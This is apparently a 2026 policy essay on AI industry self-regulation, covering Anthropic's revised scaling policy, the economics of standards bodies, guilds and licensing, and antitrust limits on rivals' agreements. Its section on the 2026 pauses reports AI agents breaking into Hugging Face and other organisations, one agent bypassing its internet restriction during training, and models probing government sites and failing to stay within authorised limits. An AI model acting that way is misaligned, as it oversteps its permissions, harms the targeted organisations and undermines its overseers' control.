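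Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. Every three to six months, it explains in a Risk Report how dangerous its models are and why it decided to go ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but doesn't promise to reach. If a competitor has better safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is similar.

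Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had been surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models existed by the time such trials finished. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, as "currently not possible".

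Thomas quotes Anthropic as saying that commitments of its own made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the most powerful models. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

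Many critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, though he conceded that it had been easy to think otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that piece replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that Anthropic was giving up firm barriers to release and would rely instead on arguments it found reasonable.

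Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, liked the Risk Reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company justifies one small risk after another. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) noted that the change to the pledge came in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, and Anthropic did not cite the dispute among its stated reasons.

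The pledge had been getting weaker for some time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version allowed it whenever a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits to some lapses in the first year. In one case, it completed its tests three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushed tests would be worse. The delay probably did no harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But Anthropic wrote the rule, broke it, judged the breach and changed the rule without needing anyone else to agree.

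Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer the policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. This is a reasonable defence of version 3.0, but it also counts heavily against voluntary pledges, because the company that made this one had the highest safety grade.

They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse, and one of the Index's reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the decision can't have started the retreat, because OpenAI and Google had made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did by June 2025, eight months before version 3.0.

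The old pledge may also have affected the prospects for regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use voluntary if-then commitments to steer governments away from binding law and towards self-governance. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the science of testing AI was too young for very prescriptive legislation. Two years later, Anthropic cited the immaturity of that science and the lack of government action as reasons for abandoning its voluntary pledge. But Anthropic also says that safety frameworks helped inspire laws in California and New York that require developers to publish them. Both effects could be real, since a company required to publish a framework can still decide how strict to make it.

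The new policy also seems to conflict with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below an intolerable level. Anthropic could reply that it is still free to decide which level is intolerable.

### Did a shared rule cause the pauses of 2026?

A few months later, developers did stop some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

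In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited this delay when he suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

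In these accounts, the companies reacted to incidents and to their own tests rather than to a shared rule. Each company chose what to stop and for how long.

OpenAI's own framework may have played a part. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, and it stopped any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. That is roughly how an if-then rule should work. Little of the credit belongs to the Seoul commitments, since OpenAI had a framework before it signed them.

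Anthropic partly paused in August, six months after it dropped its pledge, so a company can evidently pause without one. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

But these pauses don't show whether companies would keep the promise that Anthropic dropped. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product and a legal risk, so a developer has selfish reasons to fix it before continuing. The promise was also supposed to cover a model that works as intended and that customers want, but that might help someone build a biological weapon.

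The clearest case of an outside body making a company stop involved a government. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What happens when nobody enforces a promise

Companies have mostly kept the promises that are easy to keep and that anybody can check, such as publishing a framework. They have done worse with promises that might make them give up a lead over their competitors. Promising a pause was easy in 2023, when no model was close to the thresholds, but by 2026 keeping that promise might have meant delaying a product worth billions.

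Most of the remaining promises depend on what competitors do, and the wording of this condition matters. Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If five equally matched developers all adopted the old rule, they would all start with strong safeguards, and none would have an excuse to weaken them. If all five adopted the new rule, each would wait for the other four, and the safeguards would stay weak.

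One developer can make the old rule fail by ignoring it, because that gives the other four an excuse to do the same. The new rule fails even if all five would prefer strong safeguards. In that case, an industry body could help by getting every developer to strengthen its safeguards on the same day and checking that they did.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute complains that these proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. An industry body could at least draft answers before the next emergency, although an American body couldn't make Chinese developers accept them.

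In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could be more useful than another promise to be careful, because the evaluators would see whether the developer tested a model before its staff started using it. That benefit depends on the developer being unable to dismiss evaluators who report a breach.

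## Do such bodies come to protect the public or to shut out competitors?

A body strong enough to make developers keep their promises could also hurt companies outside it. If customers or governments treated its rules as compulsory, its members would decide what their competitors must do before selling a model.

A self-regulatory body's rules could be protective, restrictive or lax. A protective rule mainly reduces harm to people outside the industry, for example by requiring developers to fix a known weakness within a week. A restrictive rule, such as a $100m joining fee, mainly limits entry, output or competition. A lax rule requires almost nothing, but members can point to it whenever a legislator proposes something stricter.

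The same rule can protect the public and shut out competitors. Requiring developers to keep their models on highly secure servers makes the models harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. A useful test is whether a cheaper or more open version of the rule would prevent as much harm. If it would, and the body still insists on the original, its members are probably serving themselves.

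### Why members might set the standard too high

The economist Hayne Leland made a well-known argument for minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Patients can't easily tell good doctors from bad ones, so they pay all doctors about the same. The best doctors, who could earn more elsewhere, leave the profession. Average quality falls, patients offer less, and more good doctors leave. A minimum standard can stop this by removing the worst doctors.

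Leland then asked what standard the doctors would choose for themselves. If a harder exam removes the weakest 100 of 1,000 doctors, patients gain because the average doctor is better, but lose because there are fewer doctors. Both changes let the remaining 900 doctors charge more, so they will want to keep raising the standard after patients have stopped benefiting. Leland concluded that a profession might set its standard too high or too low, but that too high was more likely.

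Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied a similar problem in *The Self-Regulating Profession* (1981). In their model, a profession that controls its own size has reason to stay smaller than its customers would like. They also considered letting a second, less qualified profession compete with it, as nurse practitioners do with doctors.

These models fit AI imperfectly because they are about quality that customers pay for, and customers won't pay much for safeguards that protect strangers. A strict rule could therefore raise developers' prices mainly by restricting supply. An AI body might favor rules that keep competitors out over rules that only cost its members money, unless its members fear sharing the blame for an accident.

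### A rule that costs $20m a year

Some safety work costs about the same however large the company is. If a rule made each developer spend $20m a year on tests, secure servers and auditors, a company with yearly revenue of $20bn would spend 0.1% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $50m would spend 40%, and would probably sell itself, close, or stop building the models the rule covers.

The large company might profit from this rule even if the rule prevented no harm. If the small company closed and its customers moved to the large one, the large company would gain $50m in sales. If half of that were profit, it would have spent $20m to gain $25m.

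In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can gain from a rule that makes its own work more expensive, provided the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. The company doesn't have to sell at a loss for years in the hope that its rivals will run out of money first.

The burden on the small company depends on how the rule is designed. The table shows compliance costs as a share of revenue, assuming that each company covered by the rule spends $20m on compliance.

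| Design | Small company, ordinary model | Small company, frontier model | Large company, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer complies and pays for itself | 40% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Only frontier developers comply, and each pays for itself | 0% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Only frontier developers comply, and they share the cost by revenue | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An exemption for ordinary models helps a company that isn't competing at the frontier, but not a small company that has caught up. Sharing the cost helps both, although the large company then pays $39.9m instead of $20m. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, already charges its members partly according to their income. An AI body could pay for at least the tests this way, though each developer would still have to protect its own servers.

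### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how restrictive rules win support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban. Bootleggers also liked the ban, and quietly made money from it, because it closed their legal competitors once a week.

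The Baptists in such a coalition may get their rule but lose control of its details. From the late 1970s, American law in effect required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining interests wanted utilities to keep buying their dirtier coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let many plants switch to cleaner coal, which was often cheaper.

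An AI executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also profit from a rule that slows competitors down, so motives are a poor guide to whether a safety rule protects the public. It's easier to check whether the rule limits a harm or requires one expensive way of preventing it.

### When members prefer lax rules

According to the theory of Maxwell and colleagues, companies offer just enough self-regulation to make a campaign for a law pointless, which gives members of a self-regulatory body a reason to keep its rules weak. A body run by the largest developers could combine weak rules with restrictive ones by being lenient about what its members do badly and strict about what only they can afford.

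Civil society groups mostly worry that self-regulation will be too lenient. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They complained that the public can't tell whether companies follow best practice or even their own commitments. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

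The request about state laws matters because members benefit most from a lax rule when nobody else can impose a stricter one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors announced a change that would leave more protective state laws in force.

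### Guilds and licensed occupations

Guilds have the longest record of any self-regulatory bodies. In *The European Guilds* (2019), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie collected thousands of observations of craft and merchant guilds spanning several centuries. Guilds said that they protected customers from bad work and trained the young. Ogilvie found that they often excluded women, Jews, migrants and people too poor to pay the entry fee, on grounds that had little to do with skill. Their inspectors were often fellow members, and their penalties for bad work tended to be mild.

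Guilds could keep people out largely because rulers and town councils enforced their privileges, often in return for money or other favours. Without that enforcement, a weaver excluded from the guild could still have sold cloth.

Some historians are less critical of guilds, and some guilds were more open. S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds made it worthwhile for masters to train apprentices. Tim Leunig, Chris Minns and Patrick Wallis studied London apprenticeships from 1600 to 1749 and found that most apprentices had no previous connection to their master, so outsiders could get in. But even Ogilvie's critics would have trouble explaining how excluding women protected quality.

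Researchers can better measure the effects of modern occupational licensing. In most American states, a board decides who may work as a barber or a dentist, for example, and the state punishes anybody who works without a licence. The share of American workers who needed a state licence rose from less than 5% in the early 1950s to 25% in 2008, according to a 2015 White House review. Most of this growth came from states licensing more occupations, not from growth in already licensed ones. The review found that licensing came with higher prices in nine of eleven studies of prices, but with better quality in only two of twelve studies of quality.

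Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated in 2023 that licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by 29%. They also estimated that workers and customers together lost 12% of the value they would otherwise have got from the occupation. We can't infer much from these estimates about surgeons, whom every state licenses, because states disagree about licensing mostly where the case for it is weak.

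Licensing has also saved lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940 and estimated that licensing them reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives of the time had little formal training, so even basic requirements could prevent infections, whereas barbers seem much less likely to harm customers through ignorance.

### Anaesthetists

American anaesthetists became much stricter about safety without any law requiring it. In the early 1980s, an insurer owned by Harvard's medical institutions was paying a great deal for accidents under anaesthesia. In 1985, the heads of anaesthesia at Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients during operations. For example, an anaesthetist had to stay in the room and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA)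 adopted national standards in 1986. By 1990, it also required a pulse oximeter, a device that clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood.

John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, reported the results in 1989. The hospitals had ten serious accidents due to anaesthesia among about 757,000 fairly healthy patients before the standards, and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, they would have had about three in the second group, and one or none by chance about one time in six. A Danish-led trial with more than 20,000 patients later found that pulse oximeters helped doctors notice low oxygen, but found no clear reduction in deaths. Anaesthesia became far safer over these decades, but drugs and training also improved, so nobody knows how much the standards contributed.

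The same society has been much less generous to a competing profession. It has long opposed letting nurse anaesthetists work without a doctor's supervision. Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell found in 2010 that deaths and complications did not rise in 14 states that had dropped this requirement for Medicare patients. (The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study, so both sides had a financial interest.)

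The ASA's monitoring rule covered how members should do their work, and any hospital could comply by buying a fairly cheap device. The ASA's position on supervision is about who may do the work. A self-regulatory body is probably more trustworthy on how work should be done than on who may do it.

### A general tendency, or a matter of who is in charge?

The evidence on licensing and guilds suggests that such bodies tend to restrict competition, but only when they can control entry. Responsible Care could not control entry, and its main fault was that it was too lax. INPO included every American nuclear operator, so it had no one in the industry to exclude.

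It is hard to show that better governance prevents these bodies from shutting out competitors. Rebecca Haw Allensworth counted 1,790 American licensing boards in 2017 and found that the law required 85% of them to have a majority of members from the licensed occupation. This fits the theory that practitioners use boards against newcomers, but researchers have relatively few boards without this requirement to compare them with.

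Open membership and appeals address the problem more directly. If any company that meets a published test can join, members can't reject a company for being a rival, though they can still write a test that it will fail. An appeal to someone outside the industry helps with this if the outsider can strike down the test itself as well as correct mistakes in applying it. Courts sometimes provide such an appeal under competition law, but a lawsuit can take years, and a start-up may go out of business before it ends.

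### Cohere's "cartel"

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant American companies writing them for everybody and deciding how fast the technology advances.

Gomez gives two historical examples. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies a special status for use in its capital rules. It never published criteria for other agencies to qualify. It recognised a few more over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. These agencies then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis. In 1985, Europe's car manufacturers obtained an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and service.

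The rating agencies are the better comparison, because they show how a rule that restricts entry can also lead to lax standards. Companies paid the agencies to rate the securities they issued, and a new agency could not easily enter the market and win investors' trust by being stricter. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI may set the qualifications for auditors. If it approves only three or four auditors and the developers pay them, it could create a similar problem.

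In both examples, however, a government supplied the power to exclude. Three AI companies that agree on a standard can't stop Cohere from selling a model that doesn't meet it. A standards body could eventually gain that power under a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests that developers at first share frontier models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests work well, a model might have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

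Customers could also give such a body the power to shut out competitors. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, which may prefer a supplier whose models have been officially tested. Cohere could then lose business because its models were exempt from the tests.

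Something similar happened to companies that supply tracking and advertising tools to websites when the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer such suppliers in the week after and were more likely to keep the largest ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

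Cohere has its own commercial reasons for complaining. It hopes to build a transatlantic AI company by acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha, a deal that would value the combined company at around $20bn (Fortune, 2026). Distrust of American developers should help it win customers. Cohere accepts some joint promises, and had already joined the White House commitments when Gomez spoke to Axios (2023). He objects to who would be in charge, and wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

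His complaint about the pace of progress is weaker as a charge of exclusion. Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough, which would give companies like Cohere time to catch up. The slowdown would instead hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports fears that it would strengthen the largest companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether developers need any such exemption.

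### The reply from the leading developers

The leading developers reply that their rules would reach only the most capable models. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. Any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model. The board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and TechCentral describes it as having an independent majority.

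In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in four areas, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for lighter requirements for small companies that aren't working at the frontier.

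The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140m. A compliance cost of $20m would be a seventh of that, which is a significant expense, but a company that can spend $140m on one training run is not a small start-up.

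Hassabis would use test scores instead, which is riskier for small competitors. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled much more expensive ones, and said that its final training run had cost about $5.6m, excluding earlier research and experiments. A compliance cost of $20m would have been more than three times that. But dangerous capabilities are just as dangerous in a cheap model, so test scores are a better basis for a protective rule. The cost-sharing in the table would let a body use test scores without pricing out the next low-cost developer.

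The standards body itself would choose and update the tests, so whoever controls it could decide which competitors to include. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the anonymous newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Board members who work for one developer should therefore not have access to another developer's unreleased model or vote on whether it passes.

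The newsletter also describes close financial ties among the large AI companies. Microsoft, for example, owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Google both competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it. Three founding members with such ties might not check one another as well as unrelated companies would.

These points apply to the proposals, which the actual body might not follow. The Standards Authority is reportedly going ahead without the government oversight that Hassabis and Amodei both wanted.

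### Open-weight developers

Hassabis would treat closed models and open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, alike, but the same rules can affect their developers differently. For example, he wants developers to deal with critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers overnight. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it or take back the old copies.

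A strict rule on fixing weaknesses could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. Such a ban might be justified. The safety argument for it is strong, because a criminal can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and nobody can switch the model off. But the ban would also help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google profit by removing cheap alternatives to their products. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compares such restrictions to letting the makers of new drugs design an approval process too expensive for generic ones.

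Supporters of open models also have a safety argument. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, says security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. This is plausible for software flaws, since more defenders can find and fix them. It's less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

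In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a public letter supporting open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed the letter, as did Cohere. The leading developers are therefore not united against open models, although signing a letter commits a company to less than giving a competitor a vote on the rules would.

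A fair rule would start with the extra danger an open release creates. A body could test each open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since some users will run it that way, and allow the release if the model adds little to what criminals can already do. Weak open models would pass easily, and developers of strong ones would at least know what they had to show.

### Meta and Nvidia

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and fears that regulation would slow innovation.

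Opposition from Meta and Nvidia is weak evidence that the planned body would shut out competitors, because both companies would have reason to oppose one that only protected the public. Neither is a small company that can't afford $20m. Meta has often released open-weight models, and it would have to follow rules that three of its rivals had drafted. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train more models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales even if nobody shut out any competitor.

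Meta and Nvidia have accepted some common commitments at the White House's request. Both signed its AI accord, along with other companies, and in December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The two companies may object less to outside checks than to checks designed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A voluntary accord is also easier to accept than a body that can punish its members.

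### The companies that use AI

Companies that use AI also want a say. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council on 19 November. The council is a lobbying group rather than a self-regulatory body. Its members complain that policymakers have left them out, even though they manage many of the risks of using AI.

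John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave the example of incident reports. Developers have to report incidents to regulators but don't have to tell the businesses that use their models. A bank might keep using an AI agent for weeks after its developer learned that similar agents had ignored their instructions. A rule requiring developers to warn customers promptly would protect those customers, cost little, and shut out no competitors.

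Giving such companies seats would make a standards body more like one of Olson's encompassing groups. The companies could also resist restrictive rules, because they pay more when fewer developers compete. But Bailey also worries that a developer or the government might use a "kill switch" to abruptly shut down a model that an airline or hospital depends on. This concern is legitimate, and backup systems would help, but it also gives the council's members a reason to oppose a shutdown when the model mainly endangers other people.

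## What may rivals agree on under competition law?

The head of Cohere accused the leading American developers of wanting a "cartel", which raised a legal question as well as a political one. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits rivals from agreeing not to compete. A safety body exists so that rivals can make agreements, and some of the most useful ones might be illegal.

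The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. For example, the only two bakeries in a town can't legally agree to bake fewer loaves. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If the bakeries share a delivery van, a court would ask whether this makes bread cheaper or helps them divide up the customers.

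This classification often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier counted 222 final judgments under the rule of reason from 1999 to 2009, and defendants won all but one. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it.

### Six cases

In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), makers of original dresses had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the agreement. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal and refused to consider whether it was a reasonable response to copying. An industry body therefore can't enforce its rules by organizing a boycott of outsiders, even if the outsiders are doing something wrong.

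In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why. The Supreme Court accepted that securities law expected the exchange to discipline people, but held that it had broken antitrust law by giving him no notice or hearing. A standards body should therefore tell a company why it is excluding it and let the company answer. In a 1985 case about office suppliers, the Court added that expelling a member without a hearing isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need. An influential AI safety body therefore needs to be more careful about these procedures than one that companies ignore.

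*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is the most awkward precedent for AI self-regulation. The society's code of ethics banned engineers from competing on price, because low bids might lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Rivals can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe, yet people who warn of an AI race are making more or less that argument. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, notes the close resemblance.

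*Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code for boilers. An executive at a leading manufacturer, who was also a volunteer official of the society, helped arrange a letter implying that a competitor's device was unsafe. Salesmen then showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. A standards body needs strict rules on conflicts of interest because it can be held liable for what volunteers do in its name.

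In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a model code that many states copied into law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and won the vote by 394 to 390. The US Supreme Court rejected their defence that this was a form of lobbying, which is usually exempt from antitrust law. It also wrote favourably about safety standards based on objective expert judgment, provided that the procedures keep members with a financial interest from biasing them. That condition matters for a safety body run by three developers, because they have a financial interest in the standards it sets.

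The last case, *North Carolina Dental* (2015), involved a state licensing board made up mostly of practising dentists. It had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. States are usually exempt from federal antitrust law when they restrict competition, but the Court held that a board controlled by competitors shares this exemption only if the state actively supervises it. Official status alone would therefore not protect an AI standards body controlled by competing companies.

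### Which AI agreements are riskiest?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, names three main concerns about cooperation between AI developers: limiting output, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. The table ranks five possible agreements. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement because it applies cases about dresses and boilers to AI.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason | How to reduce the risk |
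|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Every company can still sell what it likes | Leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Using common tests | Low to moderate | Results help customers compare models, but members could design a test for a rival to fail | Let outside experts choose the tests, and publish the reasons |
| Common release thresholds | Moderate | Members agree not to sell certain products | Base the threshold on evidence of danger, and let companies exceed it |
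| Refusing to deal with non-members | High | It resembles the dress guild's boycott | Let each company decide alone, and allow appeals |
| Slowing development together | Highest | It resembles an agreement to limit output | Have the government require it |

Companies can share threat information with some confidence. Experts quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* cited a past statement by US authorities that antitrust law allows companies to share cybersecurity information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement probably benefits from its narrow list of permitted uses, and competitors can learn little about a company's prices from a jailbreak.

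Joint testing gets riskier when it involves unreleased models, because a company that tests a rival's next model learns what the rival is about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason. Testing is most useful before release, and an independent tester could reduce the risk by telling each developer only its own results.

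A common release threshold carries less legal risk as a minimum than as a maximum. Companies that agree every model must pass a certain test can still compete by being more careful than the test requires. If they agree that nobody will be more careful than that, they have stopped competing on safety. The US Justice Department used antitrust law against a similar alleged agreement in 1969, when it sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The defendants settled without admitting the charge.

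A joint refusal to deal with non-members would be most dangerous where the members control something everybody needs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent out computing power. If they jointly refused to rent it to any developer outside a safety body, a small company could have nowhere to train its models. Each could still refuse a reckless customer if it made that decision independently.

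### Could a code of ethics get round the problem?

In a paper published by the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe looks for a legal way for AI engineers to agree not to build unsafe systems. Courts have sometimes treated professions more leniently than ordinary businesses. In *California Dental* (1999), for example, the Supreme Court required a full weighing of the effects of a dentists' rule against misleading advertising, partly because patients can't easily judge dental work.

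O'Keefe derives three conditions for rule-of-reason review from such cases. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must aim to correct a market failure, such as customers knowing less than the professionals. A code of ethics for AI engineers could plausibly meet all three. O'Keefe notes that this is only an argument for avoiding the per se rule, and that a court might still rule against the code after weighing its effects.

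The first condition is a problem for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, not engineers. They could encourage their staff to start a professional body, but a judge would probably ask whether the companies were behind it, especially if the body's code matched their plans.

The condition about output is also harder to meet than it first appears. O'Keefe argues that refusing to make a defective product doesn't fix its price for the producers' benefit. This argument works for a rule against models that fail a specific test, but less well if "unsafe" covers every model better than those already on sale, because companies could then keep earning money from their old models without fear that a rival would release a better one. O'Keefe also suggests that engineers arguably have no financial interest in the agreement, but many AI engineers own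 shares in their employers.

The most serious difficulty is that the benefits must go to customers. O'Keefe says that the market failure can't be the risk to the public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety rule delays a model by a month. Customers lose $1bn by waiting and gain $0.2bn because the model has fewer faults, and the rule also prevents $5bn of expected harm from bioterrorism. The rule makes society $4.2bn better off, but an American court would probably leave out the $5bn and compare $0.2bn with $1bn. The doctrine is therefore least helpful for preventing harm to people other than customers, which is the main reason to want a safety body.

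A body could defend its rules as information for customers. Banks and hospitals want to know which models are secure, and a certificate would help them choose. This is a good argument for testing whether an AI agent obeys instructions, but a weak one for a rule about biological weapons, which most customers would never notice.

O'Keefe's medical example is less comforting than it looks because the defendant eventually lost. In *Wilk* (1983), an appeals court held that the American Medical Association's rule against working with unscientific practitioners, including chiropractors, should escape per se treatment. But a judge later found that the association had gone further than its concern for patients could justify. The dentists in *California Dental* did eventually win. Rule-of-reason review is valuable because it gives a safety body a chance to defend itself, but a cautious company lawyer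 will want more assurance.

O'Keefe also notes that apparently nobody except the plaintiff in *Professional Engineers* has challenged a canon of engineering ethics under antitrust law. This is weak evidence that AI canons would be safe from antitrust challenges. An engineering ethics board once ruled that an engineer couldn't remove emergency exit lights from a building's plans to save money, but few people would sue over exit lights. A rule that holds back a product worth billions would attract much more attention.

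### Slowing down together

The hardest case is the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

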